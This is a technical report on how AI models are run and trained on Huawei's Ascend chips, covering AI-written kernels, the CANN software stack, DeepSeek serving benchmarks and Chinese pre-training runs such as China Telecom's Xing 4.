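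These results probably overstate CAKE's performance. They combine its best result for each operator across several revisions of the benchmark, so no single run achieved them all. Many of the same Huawei researchers worked on the benchmark and CAKE.

CAKE can keep improving a kernel that already works. In one experiment on an older Ascend chip, it used 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to a language model to improve an operator that combines a recurrent calculation with a convolution. The total time over 20 test cases fell by 47 percent, from 1,452 to 776 microseconds. The final kernel took 12.6 times the theoretical minimum time on average, down from 25.7 times. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better kernel could close, because the minimum excludes unavoidable delays.

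### AuraKernel on kernels from a real model

Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built AuraKernel to speed up their training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. It starts from a working kernel. For matrix multiplications and similar operations, a mathematical solver first estimates how long each way of dividing the work would keep the chip's units busy, and picks a promising one. A language model then edits the code, tests it and profiles it. AuraKernel accepts a new version only if it is at least 2 percent faster, because smaller differences could be measurement noise. The model may not move computation outside the timed code.

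*SLAI T-Rex* reports these gains, among others:

| Kernel | Time before (ms) | Time after (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, forward | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| Sparse attention, backward | 32.9 | 26.5 | 1.24 |
| Normalization, forward | 20.9 | 1.76 | 11.9 |
| Normalization, backward | 27.7 | 8.09 | 3.42 |

In sparse attention, each token uses a selection of earlier data. The original kernel reloaded this data for every token, although the selections for neighboring tokens are almost the same. AuraKernel processed several tokens together and loaded the shared data once. The normalization kernels improved more because the originals were badly organized, with a loop that left the chip's vector units idle. Across 14 operators of this simpler kind, the average speedup was 2.06 times.

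### Results on CUDA and on Meta's mixed hardware

Dai and colleagues built CUDA Agent by training ByteDance's Seed1.6 model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Many of the 6,000 practice tasks combined several PyTorch operations. The table gives the results on KernelBench, with torch.compile as the baseline.

| System | Correct | Faster than the baseline | Average speedup |
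|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6 before this training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| CUDA Agent | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had no special training for this work. Both date from late 2025, so current general models probably do better. On the 50 hardest tasks, CUDA Agent's average speedup fell to 1.52. These figures are not directly comparable with CAKE's because the tasks and baselines differ.

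Meta's KernelEvolve is better evidence on porting kernels between chips. Meta runs its advertising models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. Optimizing one kernel for one of these chips used to take an expert two to eight weeks, and KernelEvolve reduces this to hours. It writes mostly in Triton, which has compilers for all three. It produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operators on each chip. In Meta's products and language models, its kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions.

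As with Ascend, models have been trained on little or no code for MTIA, so Meta gave the model a library of hardware rules, advice and sample code to consult. The result suggests that a chipmaker with good internal documentation can make up for a lack of public code.

For Meta, getting a kernel to work can matter more than making it fast. Its advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if the accelerator lacks one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers. In one case, doing so raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. AI-written kernels can remove the need for those servers even if they run much slower than the hardware allows.

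### How much of CUDA's advantage AI can remove

If AI can write a good kernel for any chip, Nvidia's large stock of code should matter less. AI is already getting better at writing correct kernels. The best model in *MultiKernelBench* solved 2.5 percent of Ascend tasks in July 2025, and SAGE solved 95.5 percent in September 2026. The comparison exaggerates the progress because SAGE had up to 30 attempts and was tested on different tasks. However, a company porting a model would also let its system try many times.

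AI is less likely to remove CUDA's speed advantage soon. CAKE's hardest kernels are often slower than Huawei's own, and Nvidia's customers can also use AI to improve their kernels. The gains so far on Ascend should mostly help with the many ordinary operators that nobody has had time to tune.

Faster kernels also have a limited effect on a whole system. In the training run for which researchers built AuraKernel, communication between chips took 52 percent of the chips' total kernel time. The backward step of sparse attention took about 17 percent of the computation time, more than any other operation. Making it 1.24 times as fast saves roughly 1.6 percent of total kernel time, and removing it completely would save about 8 percent. Tests of single kernels leave out communication, and CANN Bench restricts kernels that run several streams of work at once, a common way to overlap communication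 with computation.

Kernel tests also miss errors that appear only in a complete model. Huang's port of V4-Flash, for example, mixed up parameters between dies, which a test on a single die could not have revealed. Small numerical errors can build up during training. When AuraKernel stored some intermediate results of sparse attention with less precision, the researchers compared the kernel's outputs and also checked that training remained stable.

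Reliability over time is even harder to test. CANN Bench runs each operator in a fresh process, so a kernel that slowly used up memory could pass every case and still crash a training run after several days. Engineers would then have to find the fault among thousands of chips, and Nvidia's customers have had many more years to practice this with CUDA.

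## Running models on Huawei's chips and software

Besides good kernels, a model running as a service needs software to reserve memory, launch the kernels, move data between chips and recover from faults. On Huawei's Ascend chips, CANN does most of this. DeepSeek now serves the public on Huawei's newest Ascend chips, but a smaller team that used an older generation in 2026 had to write its own patches for the software.

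### The chip and the layers of CANN

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two identical dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes each die as having 24 cube cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 vector cores, which do the other arithmetic.

Suppose a layer multiplies two matrices and sets negative results to zero. On an H100, one processing unit can do both steps. On an Ascend chip, a transfer engine first copies pieces of the matrices into on-chip buffers. A cube core multiplies them, a vector core sets the negative results to zero, and another transfer writes the output to memory. The kernel has to specify each transfer and make each unit wait for the data it needs. A late transfer leaves the cube core idle, and a wrong address can crash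 the kernel.

CANN's layers largely correspond to CUDA's.

| Job | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Control the chip | Ascend driver | GPU driver |
| Reserve memory and launch kernels | CANN Runtime | CUDA runtime |
| Write new kernels | Ascend C | CUDA C++ |
| Represent compiled code above machine code | Virtual instruction set | PTX |
| Supply ready-made kernels | Operator package and acceleration libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
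| Move data between chips | HCCL | NCCL |
| Record a series of kernels and replay it | ACL Graph | CUDA Graph |

CANN also includes the Graph Engine, which takes a whole model, combines neighboring operations and plans their memory use. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch's own compiler can do similar work and generate new kernels as a program runs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) found no equivalent of that compiler in the software commonly used to serve models on Ascend. If the library has no suitable combined kernel, the chip runs the operations one by one.

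### From closed software to open code

Epoch AI, a research group, dates CANN's first release to 2018, 11 years after CUDA's. Early users struggled with it. McMahon cites a Huawei researcher who found that CANN made Ascend chips "difficult and unstable to use", and an intern who called working with the 910B "a road full of pitfalls." The intern could rarely find solutions online and sometimes needed help from Huawei's engineers.

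Huawei made up for CANN's small user community by sending its own engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to rewrite and tune their CUDA-based training code for CANN. Nvidia had done the same in CUDA's early years. The approach works for a few large customers, but Huawei can't send a team to every university laboratory.

Opening the code lets other customers solve problems themselves. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025), said the company would make its money from AI hardware and publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, Huawei promised only open interfaces. Outsiders can use these to connect their own tools, much as they can write compilers that produce PTX, but they can't inspect or repair Huawei's compiler. Huawei did plan to publish the source code of its kernel libraries, while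 Nvidia keeps the source code of cuBLAS closed.

Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) set out the timetable. The operators were due in September, and the Graph Engine, Ascend C and the inference software MindIE were due in December. The company also promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 quadrillion operations per second of computing power each year, roughly the combined peak of 1,900 Ascend 910C chips. Customers outside China have been able to rent clusters of the newer Ascend 950 since November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

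### How the Ascend 950 resembles a GPU more closely

On earlier Ascend chips, a vector instruction applied one operation to a block of numbers. CUDA programmers write instructions for a single thread, and the GPU runs many threads at once, each of which can read from a different address. The Ascend 950 supports both styles. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investor newsletter, interprets the addition as a way to improve compatibility with CUDA. Developers still have to translate or rewrite CUDA code, but they can keep more of its structure.

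Huawei also reduced the chip's smallest memory read from 512 bytes to 128. This helps with sparse attention and other operations that read scattered data. If a kernel needs 1,000 scattered entries of 128 bytes each, a chip that reads 512 bytes at a time moves 512,000 bytes and uses a quarter of them, while the 950 moves only the 128,000 bytes needed.

The 950 can also calculate directly with the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that recent models use. Because the 910C lacks this ability, Huawei and SiliconFlow had to convert DeepSeek-R1 to 8-bit integers. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored at most 0.73 percentage points below DeepSeek's own service, and on five it scored higher.

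Huawei sells the 950 in two main versions with the same compute die. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and is for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the prompt. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and is for training and for decode, the stage in which a model generates its answer. Epoch AI puts the 950's 8-bit arithmetic speed at about half that of an H100, so Huawei relies on connecting many chips.

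### Many weak chips in one system

CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs and 192 CPUs across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Its 910Cs have a combined peak of about 300 quadrillion operations per second, according to Xu. That is almost twice the 16-bit peak of 72 Nvidia B200s, although each 910C's peak is only about a third of a B200's. Huawei and SiliconFlow report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent below bandwidth within a server, so software can mostly ignore which server a chip is in. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

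Fast links between so many chips suit mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. To generate text with R1, Huawei and SiliconFlow used 160 chips, or 320 dies, and put one expert on each die. The dies held R1's 256 routed experts, 32 extra copies of busy ones and 32 copies of the expert that every token uses. No die had to run several experts in turn, but every token's data had to cross the network in every MoE layer.

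The engineers overlapped network traffic with computation, as DeepSeek had done on the H800. This made decode only 6 to 9 percent faster, compared with a reported 35 percent on H100 clusters, because the faster network left less waiting time to eliminate. Prefill became 23 to 31 percent faster.

Huawei's next step, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much harder to program. Xu announced it for late 2026 with up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets, which on paper can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 4,100 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't build a network this large in which all chips communicate at full speed at once. The design instead joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a 1,024-chip pod, and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip pass through links that many other chips share.

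Software therefore has to assign each part of a model to particular chips. Placing experts that exchange a lot of data in the same rack keeps most traffic on the short links, while scattering them across the system can congest the shared links and leave chips waiting for data, however high their combined peak performance. Nvidia's programmers face a similar problem once a job outgrows a 72-GPU rack, but each Nvidia chip does more work, so they need fewer chips for the same job. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures outsiders need to judge how well the SuperPoD handles such traffic.

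Larger systems also have more parts that can fail. For a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s, Huawei replaced 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units and claims 99.8 percent availability, which would still mean about 17 hours of downtime a year.

### What one team had to repair

In a July 2026 study, Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, documented what it took to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 accelerators. The study covers two workloads. In one, V4-Flash graded the answers of 20 other language models to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts per model. In the other, a version of V4-Flash that Yu's team had combined with the image-reading part of a Qwen model answered test questions about images.

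Both workloads ran on vLLM, the open-source serving program, with its Ascend plugin. Yu had to apply 12 patches to the plugin before the workloads ran correctly, and grouped the problems, both fixed and unfixed, into eight classes.

| Class of limitation | Example |
|---|---|
| Gaps in the software's coverage | The image model started normally but crashed on its first real prompt |
| Fragile combinations of ways to split a model | A feature that divides data among chips produced mismatched sizes when the input included images |
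| Faults inside kernels | A transfer engine tried to use an address outside its memory |
| Immature recording of kernels | The plugin warned that ACL Graph could hang or run out of memory |
| Unreliable advanced features | Settings for guessing tokens ahead changed between versions |
| Low performance ceilings | Throughput peaked at about four parallel streams of requests |
| Poor diagnostics | Log messages did not distinguish a hang from slow compilation |
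| Fragmentation | A working setup depended on exact versions, patches and settings |

Many of the bugs came from combinations that the plugin's developers had not tested. The image model took up about 540 gigabytes, so Yu had to split it across all 16 accelerators. One method of splitting it could use only eight, so Yu put some layers on one group of eight and the rest on the other. V4-Flash passes several parallel versions of each token's data from layer to layer. At the boundary between the groups, the plugin merged these versions into one and then made identical copies. The model kept producing text, but its calculations were wrong. Yu fixed this by sending all the versions across the boundary.

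To get correct results from the image model, Yu also turned off two features meant to increase speed, one that divides a sequence of tokens among the chips and one that combines expert calculations with communication. Yu ran this model without ACL Graph too, so the CPU had to launch each kernel separately. Yu tried having the grading model guess one token ahead but concluded that it was safest to leave this off.

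The kernel faults were harder to deal with. Under heavy load, a cube or vector core sometimes stopped with an error about an invalid address, and the whole service went down. The errors came from inside compiled kernels and did not identify the operation at fault, so Yu could not find the cause. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. A restart took several minutes.

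Yu gives good evidence that the image model's outputs were correct. The model scored 57.8 percent on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and 48.0 percent on the harder MMMU-Pro, at least matching its scores in its original framework. Yu reports no comparable check for the grading model, which could return plausible scores despite a small numerical error.

The study comes from one team using one machine and one line of software versions, and Yu chose demanding workloads. Yu did not run the same workloads on Nvidia's chips, so some of the problems may come from the models. The limit of four request streams probably isn't a hardware limit, because Huawei and SiliconFlow had each 910C handle 96 requests at once, though with a different model and their own serving software.

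Three months later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software mature, which also seems to conflict with this result. But they were looking at a newer chip and at code from DeepSeek, which has expert kernel programmers and Huawei's help. CANN can be good enough for DeepSeek even if a university team with an unusual model still spends much of its time on repairs.

### Launch-day support for DeepSeek-V4

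When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced within hours that its whole line of Ascend supernodes could run the model. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the two companies had worked together before the release. The support was for inference, and DeepSeek warned that short supply would limit V4's throughput until Huawei shipped 950PR supernodes in large numbers in the second half of the year.

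Other Chinese chipmakers also had V4 running that day. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads supported both V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion). MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX supported only the smaller model. Hygon also announced support. Until then, according to TrendForce, only Nvidia's chips had been ready on release day, and other chips usually took months.

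The chipmakers' announcements show that the model ran, but not how fast. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* applies a stricter standard and counts only two platforms with full support on launch day, CUDA and CANN, compared with CUDA alone for V3. AMD's chips at first produced one or two tokens per second. According to SemiAnalysis, by June V4-Pro still couldn't run across several AMD servers with the usual open-source programs, while most setups for Nvidia's chips had worked from the start.

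Nvidia's software had problems too. China AI Dispatch describes a bug in Nvidia's own serving program that silently corrupted V4's calculations until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix nine days after the launch. Yu found a similar bug on Ascend. Unlike Ascend users, Nvidia's customers could switch to two other well-tested programs while they waited for the fix.

Yu's difficulties came after Huawei's launch-day announcement and involved the same family of models. The announcement covered DeepSeek's standard models, while several of Yu's patches concerned images or a different way of splitting the layers. A company can reuse Huawei's work if it serves V4 exactly as DeepSeek released it, but may have to do its own if it changes the model.

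### How fast models run on Ascend

In early 2025, DeepSeek engineers reportedly put the 910C's inference performance at up to 60 percent of an H100's. McMahon cites this figure, which comes without details of the test. In June 2025, Huawei and SiliconFlow published measurements for R1 on CloudMatrix 384 and compared them with other teams' results on Nvidia's chips.

| Chip and source of the result | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip |
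|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei and SiliconFlow | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, SGLang's developers | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed in both stages. The 60 percent figure was for the same chip, so better software and faster links between chips probably explain much of the difference, although the tests may not have measured the same thing. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so Huawei and SiliconFlow used a larger share of their chip's capacity than SGLang's developers did.

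These results depended on slower responses, with each user receiving about 20 tokens per second. When the engineers required about 67 tokens per second for each user, a chip could serve only eight requests at once instead of 96, and its total output fell to 538 tokens per second.

DeepSeek published figures from its live service on the 950DT in December 2026, along with the code that runs it. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), V4.1-Flash starts to answer after a median of 277 milliseconds, although the average input is 98,440 tokens long. The wait is short because 97.2 percent of the input repeats text the system has already processed, such as earlier turns of a conversation, so the system reuses its stored results and calculates only the rest. Each chip in the prefill stage processes 26,030 new tokens per second at full load.

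The service then generates 137.9 tokens per second for each request. A chip handles many requests at once, so some headlines were wrong to report this as the output of a whole chip. The speed is about twice the theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second that DeepSeek's engineers calculated for V3, a different model, on a network like the H800's. It shows that Ascend can serve a demanding product with quick responses. DeepSeek gave no comparable figures for Nvidia's chips.

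The Chinese company MiniMax reported 1,589 tokens per second per chip for its M4 model on the 950DT. Downing (2026) notes in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* that this equals the speed of rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a far more powerful chip. MiniMax compared different models, so the result reflects M4's design as much as the hardware. For example, M4 stores some of its data on solid-state drives to get around the chip's limited memory.

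Comparisons between the chips themselves are less favorable to Huawei. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*, citing Reuters, places the 950PR well ahead of Nvidia's H20 but behind the H200.

### Why inference is easier to move than training

Inference needs fewer kernels than training because it has no backward pass and does not update the model's parameters. Because the model no longer changes, engineers can tune the kernels for one set of matrix sizes and check the results against the same model in its original framework, as Yu did with the image model. They can also convert the parameters to a format that suits the new chip and measure any loss of accuracy before customers use the model.

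A fault also does less damage when running a model than when training one. When one of Yu's accelerators failed, the service lost the requests in progress and a few minutes of work. A larger provider can send requests to another copy of the model while the first restarts. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model, so one fault can stop them all and force the run to restart from its last saved state.

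Ascend's hardware also suits inference because it has high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic throughput, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit arithmetic throughput of a 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the two chips would provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would provide about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

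Finally, people who use a model for inference don't have to program the chip it runs on. Customers send requests to DeepSeek's service through the same interface whether it uses Nvidia or Ascend chips. DeepSeek's engineers have to port each model, but thousands of customers can then use Ascend without learning CANN or changing their own code.

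## Training large models on Chinese chips

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI does not identify the cause, which could have been the chips, the links between them or Huawei's CANN software. Since then, several Chinese companies have reported pre-training large models on domestic chips, and China Telecom has described in detail how it did so.

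### What a training run demands

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. At the end of each step, the chips combine their results, and a program called the optimizer updates the parameters. No chip can start the next step until it has the results it needs from the others.

Training, unlike inference, needs kernels for the backward pass, and these can be far slower than the extra arithmetic in that pass would suggest. When researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute first trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend, the backward kernel for sparse attention took 6 to 37 times as long as the forward kernel, depending on the type of layer.

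Training also takes far more memory. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps three 32-bit numbers for each parameter, or 12 bytes. For V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, that comes to 19 terabytes, enough to fill 300 of the 910C's 64-gigabyte dies, not counting the model itself.

Because the chips work in step, a small delay on one holds up all the others. If each chip is late in one step out of 10,000, a cluster of 512 chips has to wait in 5 percent of steps, and a cluster of 8,192 in 56 percent. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports a similar effect. The company's engineers reserved some CPU cores for training so that background programs could not delay it. This raised throughput by 1 to 2 percent on 512 Ascend chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192.

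Faults also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails once every five years, a cluster of 8,192 has a failure about every five hours. It would train less than two-thirds of the time if each recovery took three hours, and 97 percent of the time if each took ten minutes. China Telecom's team says it cut recovery from three hours to minutes and kept its cluster available more than 96 percent of the time, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The team compares this with about 90 percent for Meta's Llama, but Llama trained on more than 16,000 Nvidia chips, about twice as many.

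Numerical errors can be harder to deal with than crashes because training carries on. China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model. At one point, the model had a lower loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) than the company's 285-billion-parameter model but did worse on tests. The engineers traced the problem to small differences between the numbers that the training and inference software produced. They had tolerated differences in the second decimal place in the smaller model, but in the larger one they had to go through the layers one by one until the differences were below 0.0000001. Some data that had caused no trouble in the smaller model also made the larger one's training unstable.

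### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend

*SLAI T-Rex*, the July 2026 report by the Shenzhen researchers, describes how they post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is much harder than the usual approach of training a small add-on. The open training recipe they started from achieved a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of only 11.67 percent. They raised it to 34.22 percent, which would shorten a 30-day job to about ten days.

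Before this tuning, communication took 52.2 percent of the chips' total kernel time.

| Type of communication | Time in one step (seconds) | Share of total kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Combining results among chips that share matrices or work on different data | 19.7 | 25.2% |
| Passing data between groups of layers | 15.0 | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 5.9 | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.2% |

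The researchers first changed how they divided the model. The memory limit had forced them to split matrices among four dies, which then had to combine their partial results. They split the attention layers' matrices between two dies instead and kept each expert's matrices whole, so the dies had less data to exchange.

The researchers also had to reduce the time chips spent waiting for data. They had split the model's layers across eight groups of chips, with data passing from one group to the next as on an assembly line. Chips at the end of the line sit idle until the first data arrive. To shorten these waits, the researchers gave each group several smaller, separate sets of layers.

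Huawei's engineers decided against using a version of DualPipe on Ascend. DeepSeek had designed that schedule around the H800's weaknesses, using it to hide expert traffic. On Ascend, it would have required each die to hold about twice as many parameters, and memory use already peaked at 52 to 55 of the 64 gigabytes. The benefit would also have been smaller, because expert traffic accounted for only 14.5 percent of communication time on Huawei's fast links.

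Next, the researchers moved the optimizer's data to the CPUs' memory and brought it back in pieces, fetching one piece while the chip worked on another. In each MoE layer, chips have to determine how many tokens each expert will receive before they can send the tokens. The researchers also had the chips run the shared expert during this wait, since it processes every token and so does not depend on those numbers.

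Finally, they improved the kernels. AuraKernel, their AI system for tuning kernels, sped up sparse attention and other slow operations. The researchers also combined many small operations. A profile of one step contained 206,503 kernel launches, not counting communication. More than half of the kernels finished in under 20 microseconds, and many did little except convert numbers or move data. In the forward pass of one common operation, SwiGLU, combining such kernels cut the number of operations from 5,376 to 896 and the time from 1.48 to 0.17 seconds. Across the seven parts of the model where they did this, the total time fell from 10.2 to 3.5 seconds, which saved roughly a sixth of the step's computation time.

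The final MFU was still below the 43.7 percent that DeepSeek measured for V3 on the H800, though the models differ and the counting methods may too. The starting point of 11.67 percent may matter more to other companies, because it shows how little of the hardware's capacity a team might get from public code before months of its own tuning.

As intended, the training raised V4-Pro's average score on four tests of operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, from 70.2 to 77.3 percent. Its results on general tests mostly held steady or improved.

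None of this shows that Ascend can pre-train such a model, because DeepSeek had already done the pre-training. In what the researchers call "continued pre-training", they trained the finished model on more text, much of it about operations research. Their published stability test used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 dies. It ran for 800 steps without numerical failures and processed at most 0.84 billion tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

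In an earlier announcement, in June, the Shenzhen government had claimed a larger-scale achievement, saying that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The announcement probably referred to the same project. Feng (2026) noted at the time, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

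### How China Telecom pre-trained a model on 8,192 Ascend chips

China Telecom's Xing 4 is better evidence on pre-training. Its main model is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. The company pre-trained it on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips using MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch, the usual framework.

The engineers designed the model around the 910C chip, which is good at multiplying matrices but weaker at vector arithmetic and at moving data to and from memory. Every layer adds work that the chip does less well, such as normalization and choosing experts. The engineers therefore compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer model that had wider experts and a similar total size. They chose the 45-layer model, which trained about 10 percent faster.

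They then tested changes to the training software on 1,024 Ascend processors, using texts of 262,144 tokens.

| Setup | Time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Layers divided into four groups | 36.4 |
| Parameters divided among chips instead | 31.8 |
| Same, with less repeated work in the optimizer | 28.9 |
| Same, with selected results kept in memory | 26.9 |
| Optimizer change plus earlier backward calculations for sparse attention | 24.5 |

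China Telecom's first change was to remove the assembly line. With four groups of layers and eight batches of data, chips on such a line are idle 27 percent of the time under a standard schedule. China Telecom instead spread each layer's parameters over the chips within one of Huawei's large systems. The chips gather a layer's parameters just before they need them and discard the copies afterward. This causes a lot of traffic, but only over the fast links inside the system. Each group of chips that holds a full set of parameters works on different data, so only the corrections to the parameters have to cross the slower links between systems.

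The optimizer change removed duplicate work. Xing 4 uses Muon, an optimizer that must process a whole matrix at once. In a simple implementation, every chip that holds a slice of the matrix assembles all of it and repeats the same calculation. China Telecom assigned each matrix to one chip, which does the calculation and sends the others their slices of the result.

The last two changes concerned memory. Training software often saves space by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. In the first change, the engineers kept the results that were slow to recalculate but took up little memory. In the second, they ran part of the backward calculation for sparse attention right after each layer, so that the chip could free the memory sooner. They tested each change separately against the 28.9-second setup and did not report a time for both together.

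The fastest setup processed 49 percent more text per second than the original. QbitAI (量子位) reports a gain of 15 to 30 percent from all the changes to the training system, with larger gains on long texts, so the tests probably overstate the benefit for ordinary pre-training.

At 24.5 seconds per step, the cluster processed about 171,000 tokens per second. This implies an MFU of roughly 4 percent, leaving out attention and assuming that each processor is one of a 910C's two dies. The true figure must be much higher, because attention took almost two-thirds of the kernel time in a profiled layer. The estimate cannot be compared with the 34 percent for V4-Pro, and it is of little use for judging pre-training on shorter texts.

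China Telecom's team gave a more favorable comparison during a livestream, saying that the 910C had started at 60 percent of the efficiency of Nvidia hardware with the same computing power and that tuning had raised this to 93 percent. The team's account in 量子位 does not include the test conditions, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The team also said that nearly all academic experience with training is on CUDA, so its engineers had to reproduce each step themselves on Huawei's software.

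### Models that companies report pre-training on Chinese chips

As of June 17, 2026, none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, according to Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026). More companies have since reported such runs. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 in June on 50,000 domestic accelerators. In December, ByteDance disclosed that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026).

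The table includes these runs and earlier ones. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips | MFU | Reported quality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus (Ant, March 2025) | 290 billion | — | Several types, some reportedly Chinese | — | Similar to other models of its size, according to Ant | Company paper; press reports on the chips' makers |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, April 2025) | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 8,192 Ascend | Over 50% | Competitive with DeepSeek-R1, according to Huawei | Company paper |
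| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, May 2025) | 718 billion | — | About 6,000 Ascend | 30% | Similar to DeepSeek-R1, according to Huawei | Company paper |
| Spark X1 (iFlytek, 2025) | — | — | Ascend | — | Similar to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to iFlytek | Company statements |
| GLM-Image (Zhipu, January 2026) | 16 billion | — | Ascend | — | Generates images, so not comparable | Company statement |
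| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, June 2026) | — | — | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | — | — | State media |
| Xing 4 (China Telecom, November 2026) | 285 billion | — | 8,192 Ascend 910C | — | Third in two Chinese rankings | Detailed company paper |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance, reported December 2026) | — | — | Chinese, type not named | — | — | Company statement in the press |

The evidence is strongest for Huawei's Pangu models and Xing 4, because their makers explain how they trained them, but all the accounts come from the companies themselves or from press reports that rely on them. Several companies have published their models' parameters, which do not reveal what chips the models were trained on. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei has released the pre-training and post-training code for a newer model, openPangu-2.0. This makes Huawei's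 claims somewhat easier to test, because others with enough Ascend chips can now try to repeat parts of the process.

The quality claims are harder to judge. In November 2026, the version of Xing 4 that China Telecom released scored 96.2 on agent tasks in SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks, 0.4 points behind the leader. It scored 73.3 on coding, ten points ahead of a July version of V4-Flash, a model of almost the same size. These are good results for a model trained on Chinese chips, but two rankings from one organization don't establish how it compares with the best American models.

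A frontier training run would also be much larger. ByteDance's researchers estimate that the leading foreign laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. ByteDance describes its Seed-OSS run as preparation for larger ones on the next generation of Chinese chips. Its managers concede that they are well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. They attribute the gap to research experience, engineering and investment, so better chips alone would not close it.

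### The dispute over which chips trained V4

DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD. The early access helped Huawei prepare its chips for inference. The arrangement also encouraged the impression that V4 was a product of Chinese hardware, but it did not show which chips DeepSeek had used for training.

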